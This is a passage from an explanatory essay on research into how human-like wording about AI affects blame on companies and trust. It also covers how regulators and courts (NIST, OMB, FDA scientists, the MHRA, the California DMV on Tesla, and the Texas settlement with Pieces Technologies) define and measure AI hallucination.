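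The researchers also chose the best-fitting of several models after collecting the data, so p-values around 0.03 are weaker evidence than they would otherwise be. The experiment is reasonable evidence that wording changes how inexperienced students judge a machine, but it provides little evidence about whether the company is held less responsible.

### When the blame has to add up to 100

Minjoo Joo, a social psychologist in Seoul, changed more than a few verbs in the three studies described in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*. The studies date from early 2022, before ChatGPT, and use stories based on real scandals.

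In Study 2, 163 people read about either an AI that put high-status people first in line for Covid vaccines or one that censored important news. Some learned that the vaccine AI was called Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who hikes, likes coffee, has a dog and loves Star Wars. Others read only that a university had developed an AI for the job. Participants then rated the fault of the AI, its programmers, the company and the government separately, on a scale from 1 to 7. The personal details raised the AI's fault rating by about two thirds of a point. The other ratings did not fall and, if anything, rose slightly.

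In Study 3, 101 participants read about an AI that kept showing a violent cartoon to a three-year-old. For some of them, the AI was described as Tony, a fun-loving guitar player able to make intentional decisions. This time participants had to divide 100 percent of the responsibility among the parties. They assigned more to Tony than to the nameless AI, and less to the company when the AI was Tony. In Study 1, 180 people had divided responsibility in the same way. For each extra point on a seven-point scale of how much of a mind they saw in the AI, they assigned the company about three percentage points less. This is only a correlation, because Joo did not vary the AI's description in Study 1.

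Arithmetic may partly explain why the company's blame fell in one study and not in the other. In the invented example below, one reader scores each party from 0 to 10 and then converts the scores into shares of the total.

| Invented example | Score, plain AI | Share, plain AI | Score, human-like AI | Share, human-like AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company | 6 | 60% | 6 | 50% |
| Programmers | 3 | 30% | 3 | 25% |
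| AI | 1 | 10% | 3 | 25% |
| Total | 10 | 100% | 12 | 100% |

The reader thinks equally badly of the company in both cases, but the company's share of the blame drops by ten points because the AI now takes up more of a fixed total. Researchers would therefore report that the human-like description had shifted blame away from the company if they collected only the shares, but not if they collected only the scores.

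Arithmetic may not fully explain the result. In the invented example the programmers' share falls in the same proportion as the company's, but in Study 3 Joo detected a fall only for the company. Joo suggests that companies have complex and opaque roles, which makes them easier to excuse than a programmer who wrote the code. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Joo used one-tailed tests, which count only changes in the expected direction, and got a p-value of 0.045 for the company. The more usual two-tailed test would give about 0.09, which most psychologists would not call significant. A one-tailed test is also lenient here because Joo had predicted that someone would escape blame, but not who. Joo advises caution as well, and notes that the company received more blame than the AI even when the AI was given a name and a guitar.

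Courts use something like both ways of asking. Deciding whether a company was careless is closer to a separate rating, since one party's carelessness does not cancel another's. Dividing damages is closer to the 100 percent task, and jurors in many American states do split fault into percentages. With damages of $1 million, the invented shares would cost the company $600,000 in the first case and $500,000 in the second. But a chatbot is not a legal person, so it would not normally appear on the form that jurors fill in. Jurors who blame the program have to put that blame somewhere else, most obviously on the company that made it. They could also decide that nobody was careless, which is the outcome that should most worry critics of the wording. None of these studies tested that possibility.

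In *The effects of AI anthropomorphism on trust and responsibility*, Mello and colleagues tested whether people shift responsibility from an AI's maker to the AI itself. In their second study, 430 people read six descriptions of an AI home assistant doing helpful and harmful things, with high, low or no human-likeness. Participants blamed the assistant more when it was more human-like. They also found "strong evidence for responsibility displacement", meaning that people who held the AI more responsible held the company less responsible (a correlation of −0.68).

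That is a strong correlation, but it compares people with one another. People who believe software can be responsible for things may blame the company less whichever description they read, and people who find the idea absurd may always blame the company. The correlation could therefore appear even if the wording had no effect on how much people blamed the company. Evidence of displacement would require people who read the human-like description to blame the company less than people who read the plain one.

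### A larger study that found almost nothing

Hou, Hao and colleagues tested ordinary public writing about AI in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, published in June 2026. They took articles about language models and about recommendation systems (the software that picks what to show people on Netflix or Amazon) and edited each into two versions. For example, one version of a passage says that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other describes the mechanisms behind the models instead. Participants answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages, passed a comprehension test and answered more questions.

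Of the 815 people in the final sample, 718 read one of these four packets. The other 97 read a "Doomsday" packet of articles warning of catastrophic harm from AI, which Hou and colleagues included to check that a single reading session could change anyone's views.

They analysed the results with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of no effect means that the data were five times as likely if the wording had no effect as if it had one. A Bayes factor can therefore be evidence that an effect is small or absent, whereas a non-significant result from an ordinary test may just mean that the study was too small.

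Hou and colleagues used thirteen measures, on topics such as loss of human control, the replacement of doctors and teachers, safety testing and who is responsible when AI causes harm. With the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect of human-like wording on twelve measures and was inconclusive on the other. The Doomsday articles, however, made people think much worse of AI's impact on society, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change. They also reduced confidence in safety testing.

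Participants read short stories of harm, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours, and ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most to least responsible. Human-like wording did not change where they ranked the developer for either technology. The plain packet on recommendation systems reworded sentences to say that companies, rather than the systems, influence what people buy. Critics ask for this kind of change, but it made no difference to the ranking.

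But the ranking is a blunt measure, because a reader who puts 90 percent of the blame on the developer and one who puts 45 percent there may both rank the developer first. The Doomsday articles changed readers' opinions about AI in general but did not move the developer's or the user's position either, so they don't show that the ranking would have picked up a change in blame. Hou and colleagues also point out that their participants read for one session, while the public has seen this vocabulary for years, and that a small effect could matter across a large population.

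### Trust

Critics of human-like language also fear that it makes people trust AI systems too much. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested this with 954 people, mostly from South Africa and the United Kingdom. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two online health services, and wrote two short pitches for each product, one in human-like language and one in plain language. For each pair, participants saw a human-like pitch for one product and a plain pitch for the other. They then chose the product they would trust more for themselves, the one they expected to give its users better output, or both.

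Overall, participants were no more likely to choose the product with the human-like pitch. Particular combinations of product and wording seemed to matter more than human-like wording in general, and age was the only participant characteristic linked to preference. The null result is more persuasive because the researchers had reason to expect the opposite. One of them, the linguist Emily Bender, is a prominent critic of such wording, and the paper opens with a list of its dangers. But the study measured stated trust in products that do not exist, which may be a poor guide to what people do with a real chatbot.

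Inie and colleagues distinguish between describing a product in human-like language and building a product that talks like a human, which other discussions often conflate. Most of the positive findings on trust concern how the product talks. In the first study by Mello and colleagues, 309 people chatted with a language model that used more or less human-like language. Users trusted the more human-like version more on every measure, largely because it seemed emotionally attuned to them.

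*Effects of framing and identity cues in science communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two experiments in Germany. In one, 862 people read a news article about a medical chatbot, and machine-like wording increased trust. In the other, 868 people talked to a chatbot that was either "Kai", with a human face and a warm manner, or "InfoBot", with a picture of a chip. Kai gave people a stronger sense of dealing with someone, which indirectly improved their opinion of it. The article result may not be due to machine-like wording in general, because that version also stressed precision and objectivity, while the human-like version stressed empathy and warmth. Readers of a medical story may simply prefer a precise adviser to a warm one.

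Messages about a system can still change what people believe is going on inside it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied 470 Americans without a background in computing. Some watched a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and others watched no video. Those who saw the companion video believed more strongly that the models had abilities such as having intentions or remembering things. A second study of 604 people nine months later found the same effect, and also found that people who had watched the machine video were less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves.

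That last finding is good news for anyone who wants companies to describe their products plainly. But it is only indirect evidence about liability, because Chen and colleagues asked whether a language model can have intentions, and a person may answer yes and still expect its maker to pay for harm it causes.

### Why the results disagree

Only a few of these experiments varied the description of an AI and also measured blame on the company in a way that allows a comparison:

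| Experiment | What people read | How they judged the company | Effect of the human-like version on company blame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Petersen and Almor | One story of harm | Separate rating, 1 to 100 | Lower in the reported model, slightly higher on average |
| Joo, Study 2 | One or two stories of harm, AI with a persona | Separate rating, 1 to 7 | No significant change |
| Joo, Study 3 | One story of harm, AI with a persona | Share of 100 percent | Lower |
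| Hou and colleagues | General articles, then new stories of harm | Rank among three parties | No change |

The studies differ mainly in whether participants judged the same incident they had read about. Petersen and Almor's students read that Dr. AI had made an error and then judged that error. Hou and colleagues' participants read general articles and then judged unrelated incidents, so any effect had to carry over from one text to another, which is harder. A juror who reads a complaint full of "the chatbot decided" is in the position of Petersen and Almor's students. A legislator who has read years of press coverage before voting on a liability bill is closer to the participants in Hou and colleagues' larger study, though with far more exposure.

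The studies also tested different readers. Petersen and Almor expected wording to have more influence on people who know little about AI, and their results for blame on the AI fit this. So do two German studies they cite, in which factory workers found a robot more human-like when the text called it Paul and had it wait "patiently" through the lunch break, but technology students did not. Hou and colleagues recruited Americans between January and May 2026, more than three years after the release of ChatGPT, while Joo's participants had probably never used a chatbot of that kind. Human-like wording may be having less effect as people get used to the products, although nobody has run the same experiment at both times to check.

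The results depend on what the researchers measured. People fairly consistently blame an AI more when a story makes it more human-like. Trust can rise or fall, depending on whether people are reading about a system or talking to it. The evidence is weakest for effects on how much people blame the company, which the argument about accountability depends on.

The strength of the treatment also matters. Tay's dog and taste in films go far beyond anything in a regulator's guidance. Tony's story includes the factual claim that the system can make intentional decisions, and a reader who believes it has good reason to blame Tony more. The single verb "hallucinate" is much closer to the edits in Hou and colleagues' articles.

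Sample size is another reason to discount the positive results on company blame. The drop in Joo's Study 3 was about a third of a standard deviation. An ordinary two-tailed test needs roughly 137 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop that size. Joo had about 50 per group, which gives a chance of around 40 percent. Small studies that do find an effect tend to overestimate it.

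These experiments suggest that human-like wording can make people blame the machine more, at least when they read about a specific harm. It is unproven whether it makes them blame the company less. Any such effect is probably small for the sort of language used in press releases and statutes.

### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment appears to have varied the word "hallucination", for example by giving some people a story in which a chatbot "hallucinated" a criminal record and others the same story with "false statement". Researchers have tested whether warnings or a chatbot's politeness help people notice invented answers, but they did not vary the term for the error. No one seems to have tested jurors, judges or legislators on any of these words either. The existing samples are students and paid online survey respondents.

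This gap matters because "hallucination" differs from the phrases in the experiments above. "Dr. AI recommended a cure" and "Dr. AI hallucinated a cure" both present the program as the one acting, but the second also suggests that it could not help it. That might lower blame on both the program and the company. It might also raise it, since a reader who has heard that chatbots hallucinate could ask why the company released one as a medical adviser.

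Researchers could easily test the effect of wording with mock jurors. Each would read one of three versions of a complaint like Starbuck's, in which the chatbot hallucinated the criminal record, the chatbot produced a false statement, or the company's product published a false statement. The jurors would then decide whether the company had been careless and set damages. Detecting a fairly small effect, a fifth of a standard deviation, would take about 390 people per version, or nearly 1,200 in all, which is only somewhat more than Inie and colleagues recruited. A better test would let the jurors hear both sides and deliberate in groups, because in a real trial the plaintiff's lawyer can answer "hallucination" with "false statement". Deliberation might remove the effect, or it might spread one juror's impression to the other eleven.

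### "Autopilot" and the regulators

Driver-assistance systems come closer to such a test, because car makers sell very similar ones under different names. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by car insurers, used these differences in a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 drivers, described in Teoh (2020), *What's in a name?* The survey covered five systems that engineers call Level 2, meaning that the car steers and controls its speed while the driver has to keep watching the road.

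In the IIHS survey, interviewers told drivers the names of the systems but not the car brands or anything else about them (AASHTO Journal, *IIHS Studies Find Motorists Get 'Confused' by Vehicle Automation Technology*). Each driver heard two randomly chosen names and said which behaviours would be safe while each system was on. Drivers were most likely to consider each behaviour safe with "Autopilot", Tesla's name. With Autopilot, 48 percent thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel, against 33 percent for Nissan's ProPilot Assist and 27 percent for Cadillac's Super Cruise (InsideEVs, *IIHS*). Six percent thought it safe to nap with Autopilot, twice the figure for the other systems.

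The most informative result is for Cadillac's Super Cruise. Digital Trends notes that the system does let drivers take their hands off the wheel in the right conditions, yet fewer people believed this of Super Cruise than of Autopilot. Drivers were apparently going by how the names sounded or by what they had heard about the systems. The survey cannot separate the two influences, because "Autopilot" was already famous and some drivers must have recognised it as Tesla's. It also measured drivers' opinions, not how they drove.

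Tesla told Digital Trends that the survey did not represent Tesla owners or people with experience of Autopilot, and added that the IIHS should presumably object to the name "automobile" too. The comparison is a decent argument, since nobody now takes "automobile" to mean something that moves by itself. But in 2018 "Autopilot" evidently still suggested its literal meaning, at least to people who did not own a Tesla, who are the people advertising tries to reach.

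California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers, filed accusations against Tesla in November 2023 over the wording of its advertising. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), Tesla had advertised "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" since May 2021, along with a claim that the system could make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat", which the cars could not do. Tesla later changed the second name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge concluded that both terms were misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days.

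The DMV adopted the findings on December 16, 2025, but softened the penalty. It put the suspension of the manufacturing licence on permanent hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with its use of "Autopilot" before suspending the dealer licence. On February 17, 2026, the DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* that Tesla had stopped using the word in its California marketing and would keep both licences.

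Tesla is contesting the finding. In a complaint dated February 13, described in Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*, its lawyers say that the DMV "wrongfully and baselessly" called the company a false advertiser, and dispute that the DMV proved its case about consumers. heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* reports that Tesla filed the case in the Superior Court of California. No ruling seems to have been reported so far. A survey like Teoh's would be useful in the dispute about proof, although Teoh's measured what drivers consider safe, not what Tesla's customers believed they were buying.

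European regulators have since gone further than California, which accepted the name "Full Self-Driving" once "(Supervised)" was added. Claims Journal reported on October 9, in *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026), that Tesla was giving up the name in Europe to help win approval for the system there. The new name, "Tesla Assisted Driving", followed German objections that the old one was misleading (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). In the United States the system is still called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

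Customers seeking money from Tesla have had less success than the regulators. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court threw out an order letting Californian customers sue Tesla as a group. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*, the judges found no proof that all the customers had seen the same allegedly false statement on Tesla's website about the cars' hardware. They did not need to decide whether the name misleads people. Individual buyers can still sue, but few would do so over the price of one option on one car.

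## How US agencies and medical regulators name and measure false output

California's DMV could object to the name "Autopilot" because Tesla had used it in advertising. Most false statements from chatbots aren't accompanied by advertising, so an agency that wants to reduce them must first define what counts as one. American and British agencies have done this in different ways since 2024. The term they chose matters less than whether anyone measured false output and whether a company that ignores the agency loses money.

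### What NIST means by "confabulation"

"Confabulation" entered American policy mainly through NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, usually called the Generative AI Profile or AI 600-1. NIST published it in July 2024 as a companion to its general framework for managing AI risk. NIST lists confabulation among twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and defines it as the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead or deceive users.

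In a footnote, NIST writes that some commenters objected to the more familiar terms "hallucination" and "fabrication" because they anthropomorphize AI, which is a risk in itself. The footnote does not apply the same objection to "confabulation", although doctors use that word for patients. Elsewhere, NIST lists inappropriate anthropomorphizing under a separate risk and suggests that companies keep a record of human images and mentions of human feelings in their products' interfaces.

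NIST's one-line definition of confabulation is narrower than the explanation that follows it, which also covers output that departs from the prompt or other input, or that contradicts something the system generated earlier in the same context. If a chatbot summarizing an article adds a correct date that the article doesn't mention, the date counts as confabulation under the explanation but not under the definition. The word "confidently" in the definition is also hard to apply, because NIST does not specify whether it refers to the tone of the text or the probabilities inside the model. If it refers to tone, a false answer that begins "I'm not certain, but" might fall outside the definition.

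NIST calls confabulation a "natural result" of how the models are "designed", since they approximate the statistics of their training data. Either side in a lawsuit could quote this wording, the defendant for "natural" and the plaintiff for "designed". The profile came out a year before OpenAI's researchers also blamed test scoring, so it doesn't discuss developers rewarding guesses. In another footnote, NIST offers a possible grouping that puts confabulation with model malfunctions rather than human misuse, which gives weak support for holding the developer responsible.

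For lawyers, NIST's most useful warning concerns "confabulated logic or citations". A language model may give logical steps towards a wrong answer or cite a source that does not exist, and NIST worries that this misleads people into trusting the answer. Suppose a chatbot gives a doctor the wrong dose of a drug, a three-line calculation and a reference to an invented trial. The calculation and the reference are false output too, and they make the doctor less likely to check the dose. Google could also cite this federal warning in Starbuck's case to argue that the chatbot's "admission", like any model's account of its own behaviour, may be made up.

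### The tests NIST suggests

The profile lists suggested actions, each tagged with the risks it addresses. In the actions tagged "Confabulation", NIST suggests that organizations verify the sources and citations in a system's output, both before and after release. It also suggests that they check claims about a model's capabilities with empirically validated methods, without extrapolating from narrow or anecdotal tests, and set minimum performance thresholds for approving a system's release.

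A more technical suggestion is to show that a metric measures what it is supposed to measure, which statisticians call construct validity. For example, a legal research company might report the share of citations that lead to no real case. That figure would not count a real case cited for something the judge never held, which could harm a client just as much.

NIST tags two of the most direct checks for falsehood with "Information Integrity", its heading for misinformation and similar problems. These checks are comparing output with known facts and using fact-checking techniques, and a compliance officer who searched the list for "Confabulation" would miss them. The profile also sets no acceptable error rate and gives no standard way to calculate error rates. It assigns actions to broad roles such as "AI Deployment", and organizations decide which actions apply to them.

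### What a voluntary document can do in law

The framework is voluntary, so a company breaks no law by ignoring the profile. But in a negligence case, a plaintiff could argue that a careful company would have checked citations as NIST recommended, and a company that had done so could use the same recommendation in its defence. A court would probably treat the profile as non-binding evidence of reasonable care.

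Legislatures can also give a voluntary document legal effect by referring to it, as Texas did in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025. Under the act, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or with another recognised framework. Because the act refers to the most recent version, a revision by NIST could change the defence without a vote in Texas.

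President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told NIST to write the profile. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but this did not cancel the profile. NIST still hosts it and does not seem to have withdrawn it as of early December 2026.

On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or "SI". NIST's AI topic page is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017) and was last edited the day after the order. In November, NIST (2026) announced a draft report on attacks against "Agentic SI Systems" and invited comments until December 18. The report's title still includes "machine learning".

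So far, the order has changed official wording but not the legal definition of artificial intelligence. Garcia (2026), in *You Can Call it SI. It's still AI*, explains that the order covers official communications and other non-statutory documents, and that "SI" for now means whatever the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence covers. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, a privacy lawyer's analysis for the professional association IAPP, also finds the legal definitions unchanged. The order calls for a proposed federal definition, which could matter later.

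Trump calls "superintelligence" a more accurate term than "artificial intelligence". "It's not artificial, it's super," he said on December 4, as quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). AI companies typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that exceeds human abilities, so an agency that buys an ordinary chatbot now has to describe it with a word that implies much greater abilities. Giella reports that some agencies still write "AI".

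### "Truth-seeking" as a term of sale

Another federal term, "truth-seeking", does affect government purchasing. In July 2025 Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which limits agencies to language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) describes the order's target as models with "ideological biases or social agendas". On December 11, 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending, issued a memo on how agencies should apply the order.

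According to Fox Rothschild's *New OMB memo imposes detailed new disclosure requirement on government contractors* (2025), a truth-seeking model must respond to users truthfully. It must also prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory" (quoted in Government Executive, 2025).

One part of the federal government chose not to use "hallucination" in 2024 because the word makes software sound human, but another part asked in 2025 for software that seeks the truth. If Hicks and colleagues are right that a chatbot has no concern for truth, no supplier could literally promise this. In practice, agencies will have to read the phrase as a list of requirements for a model's output.

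The uncertainty requirement is the easiest to test, because an evaluator can count how often a model declines to answer. But OMB's wording refers to gaps in the available information, not in what the model has learned. Reliable, consistent information about Kalai's birthday exists, so DeepSeek-V3's wrong guesses would fail the truthfulness requirement but arguably not the uncertainty requirement, which seems backwards for a rule meant to catch overconfident models.

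OMB's "truth-seeking" principle comes with duties for agencies and suppliers that NIST's profile, which uses the term "confabulation", does not impose. The Department of Energy (2026) told its procurement staff in May that all new solicitations and orders for language models must include both of OMB's principles. Government Executive reported that agencies must also review existing contracts and modify those that don't comply. Suppliers must give an agency enough information to judge whether a model complies, but agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights, the numbers that training produces (ExecutiveGov's *OMB Memo Outlines Contractual Requirements to Ensure Compliance With Unbiased AI Principles*).

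The agency can end the contract if the supplier fails to comply. Fiddler AI's *What OMB M-26-04 Means for Federal Agencies Deploying AI* adds that the requirements are "material" to a supplier's eligibility and payment. Fiddler sells software for monitoring AI, so it has a reason to make the rules sound strict. If the requirements are material, a supplier that knowingly bills the government while violating them can be sued under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages. The government would still have to prove that the supplier knew, and the supplier could reply that nobody knows which of a model's answers will be false.

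I would expect enforcement to concentrate on political slant, since that is why the order exists.

Neither the order nor the memo's definition sets a maximum error rate. A federal agency that accepts the supplier's documents could therefore buy a model that invents one in 50 of the court cases it cites, or one that invents one in 5,000.

### A definition from scientists at the FDA

Medical device regulators mostly kept the term "hallucination". Device makers already have to show that their products work and what happens when they fail, so a testable definition was more useful to these regulators than a better metaphor.

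Five people at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) centre that regulates medical devices in the United States wrote *Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025). The article is research, not FDA guidance, and does not bind manufacturers. It defines a hallucination as a plausible error, which is "impactful" if it makes the device perform worse at its task and "benign" if it has no significant effect. An obvious error that people can trace to a known fault in the device does not count as a hallucination, however much harm it does.

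One of their examples is a CT scan, an X-ray picture of a slice through the body. Collecting less data makes a scan quicker and can reduce radiation, but it leaves gaps. When conventional software reconstructs an image from a limited range of angles, it produces streaks that a radiologist can see at once are not anatomy. Granstedt and colleagues also show a scan that an AI model reconstructed from reduced data, with two loops of bowel and some plaque-like features that the patient does not have. These look real, and a radiologist could identify them as false only by comparing the image with a full scan.

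Plausibility matters because doctors check the output and are less likely to catch errors that look real. In an invented example, older software makes 20 serious errors in every 1,000 scans, and radiologists catch 19 of them. An AI version makes 5, but they look like anatomy, so radiologists catch 2. A regulator who counted only errors would approve the AI version, even though three of its errors affect treatment, compared with one from the older software.

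The drawback is that the same error can be a hallucination for one person and not for another. Granstedt and colleagues accept this, and write that the threshold for plausibility probably depends on the observer and the task. An invented diagnosis in a summary of a patient's records might fool every doctor except the one who knows the patient. A benign error can also become impactful if it stays in the record and another doctor relies on it years later. A manufacturer therefore cannot report a hallucination rate under this definition without specifying the observer and the task.

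They discuss several ways to test for hallucinations:

- Researchers can change the input slightly and see how much the output changes. Unstable systems are more likely to hallucinate, but this test does not show whether the resulting errors are plausible.
- Researchers can give images to human readers, or to a computer model of a reader, and measure how well they detect disease in cases where the diagnosis is known.
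- A "hallucination index" measures the statistical distance between reconstructed images and true ones. It produces a number, but somebody still has to choose the cut-off.
- For language models, researchers can use question sets built to provoke hallucinations, though scores vary dramatically with the wording of the instructions. Human reviewers remain the preferred standard, and they are expensive.

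Granstedt and colleagues, citing the proof by Xu and colleagues, think hallucinations cannot be removed completely. Turning a PET scan, which shows activity in the body, into a CT scan, which shows structure, requires information that the PET scan does not contain. Granstedt and colleagues write that hallucinations "must be expected" in this conversion, so they advise against using a generative model for it. That is a stricter conclusion than a defendant would draw from the proof. Inevitable errors can be a reason to warn users, and in medicine they can also be a reason not to sell the product.

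### The British regulator's simulation

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in Britain and runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and officials work through regulatory problems using real products. In February 2025 it held a workshop on hallucinations for clinicians, regulators, researchers and companies. It published the findings that October in *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, which states that it is not a formal policy position.

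The agency describes hallucinations as plausible-sounding inaccuracies, which is close to the FDA scientists' definition. Workshop participants used the word more broadly, discussing "faithfulness hallucinations", in which the output is accurate but comes from outside the system's intended scope or training data. For example, a tool built to answer doctors' questions from approved clinical guidelines might instead answer correctly from general knowledge that its underlying model learned from the internet. The answer would be accurate, but the regulator would not have assessed that knowledge as part of the device.

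This makes sense for a regulator, whose approval covers a particular product used for a particular purpose, but it would make much less sense in a defamation case, because a true statement is generally not actionable regardless of where the chatbot got it.

Participants suggested that manufacturers agree on an acceptable hallucination rate before approval and monitor it once the product is on sale. Some also proposed ruling out unsupervised language models where errors could be severe, requiring close supervision for clinical notes and summaries, and allowing more freedom for administrative work. These proposals are not law, but the MHRA can already enforce the Medical Device Regulations 2002, which require a product's benefits to outweigh its known and reasonably foreseeable risks. A manufacturer that has discussed hallucinations as a risk with the regulator and doctors would struggle to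 call them unforeseeable.

The workshop's case study was SmartGuideline, AutoMedica's tool for answering clinicians' questions from official British guidance. It retrieves relevant passages, bases its answer on them and cites them. It is meant to give no answer when it finds nothing relevant. Reviewers checked every output by hand and compared the tool with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without these features. They counted a hallucination as "major" if it could have affected a clinical decision.

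| Result | SmartGuideline (333 tests) | GPT-4o (80 tests) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Major hallucinations | 0 (0%) | 6 (7.5%) |
| Omissions | 35 (10.5%) | 0 (0%) |

An omission here means that the tool replied that it could not answer although the information was there. If a hospital counts only major hallucinations, SmartGuideline is clearly better. If it counts every failure equally, GPT-4o is better, with a failure rate of 7.5 percent against 10.5 percent. The two are equal if a major hallucination is 1.4 times as bad as an omission. Most doctors would probably put the ratio well above that, because a doctor who gets no answer can look the question up. Participants argued that missing information can be as harmful as a hallucination, or worse, but they were thinking especially of cases where the clinician does not know that anything is missing. AutoMedica changed the tool after the workshop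 to reduce omissions.

Reviewers found no major hallucinations in 333 tests of SmartGuideline, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.9 percent, or 900 per 100,000 answers. When reviewers find no errors in a set of independent tests, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit for the true rate at 3 divided by the number of tests, with 95 percent confidence. A company that wanted to advertise a much lower rate would need a much larger test.

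### Texas and the "severe hallucination rate"

Pieces Technologies, a company in the Dallas area, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000 for its software, which drafts summaries of hospital patients' conditions and treatment for doctors and nurses. At least four major Texas hospitals were using it. In a press release of September 18, 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced that his investigators had found this and similar figures "likely inaccurate", and that the figures might have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety.

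The case rested on the state's consumer protection law, the Deceptive Trade Practices Act, and settled without a trial. Holland & Knight (2024), a law firm, reports that the parties filed the settlement in a district court in late August 2024 and that the state released its claims about the metrics. Pieces paid nothing, according to Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024). For five years, Pieces must clearly disclose the meaning of any such metric it advertises and how it calculated the figure. Alternatively, it can have an outside auditor substantiate the figure, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*.

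Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing", and it maintains that it stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also said the press release misrepresented the agreement. No court ruled on the dispute, so "likely inaccurate" is a prosecutor's conclusion. The attorney general's announcement does not include a corrected rate.

The settlement, as quoted by Kelley Drye, defines a hallucination as a generative AI product creating output that is "incorrect or misleading". This is broader than any of the medical definitions because the error doesn't have to be plausible or confidently stated. The definitions differ, for example, when a hospital summary correctly says a patient is allergic to penicillin but the chart doesn't mention the allergy.

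| Source | Would the penicillin statement count? | Whom the definition binds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIST | Yes under the longer explanation, no under the one-line definition | Nobody directly |
| Granstedt and colleagues | Probably not, because it is not an error about the patient | Nobody |
| MHRA workshop | Probably, as a "faithfulness hallucination" | Nobody |
| Texas settlement | Only if it is misleading | Pieces, for five years |

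The settlement's definition does little to clarify the advertised number, though, because Pieces had advertised a rate of *severe* hallucinations. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company also claimed a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001 percent. That is one in 100,000, so a hospital buyer saw the same number given for both "severe" and "critical" hallucinations.

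An invented example shows how much difference the adjective can make. Reviewers check one million summaries of 20 statements each, or 20 million statements in total, and never find more than one bad statement in a summary.

| What counts as "severe" | Number found | Per 100,000 summaries | Per 100,000 statements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any incorrect or misleading statement | 20,000 | 2,000 | 100 |
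| It could have changed a clinical decision | 1,000 | 100 | 5 |
| It could have changed a decision, and the clinician missed it | 100 | 10 | 0.5 |
| It injured a patient | 5 | 0.5 | 0.025 |

Every figure describes the same software and the same errors, yet the highest rate is 80,000 times the lowest. A company that counts statements could advertise "less than 1 per 100,000" using either of the last two definitions, but one that counts summaries could do so only with the last. The definition in the second row roughly matches the MHRA workshop's "major" hallucination. Under that definition the claim would be false, because the actual rate would be 100 times the advertised limit for summaries and 5 times for statements.

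The number of severe hallucinations a hospital should expect also depends on whether the rate is per summary or per statement. Fierce Healthcare reports that Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. At just under 1 per 100,000 summaries, about 54 of them would contain a severe hallucination. If the rate applied to statements, and each summary had 20, there would be about 1,080 severe hallucinations.

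By the same rule of thumb as for SmartGuideline's zero, reviewers would have to check 300,000 summaries without finding a severe hallucination to support a claimed rate below 1 per 100,000. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years for one full-time reviewer. Counting statements instead of summaries would cut the work to 15,000 summaries and about eight months, but the resulting claim would be 20 times weaker. A company could have software pick out suspicious summaries for people to check, but the result would then depend on what the software missed.

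Under the settlement, Pieces could still use the narrowest definition and the most flattering unit, provided it explains both clearly. That disclosure is still an improvement for hospitals, whose staff can ask why an error that a nurse happened to catch doesn't count. Fox's *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company* lists an outside audit as the alternative, but an auditor would also have to choose a definition.

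Texas held Pieces responsible only for the hallucination rate it had claimed, not for the hallucinations themselves. Google's remark that hallucinations are "a well-known issue for all LLMs" would be much harder to attack under the same law because it makes no measurable claim. This gives companies a reason to describe their errors vaguely. A hospital can counter this by buying only if the contract states a hallucination rate, a definition of hallucination and a unit of measurement. A patient injured by a false summary could then use those terms to show what the company had promised.

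## From invented case citations to a California statute

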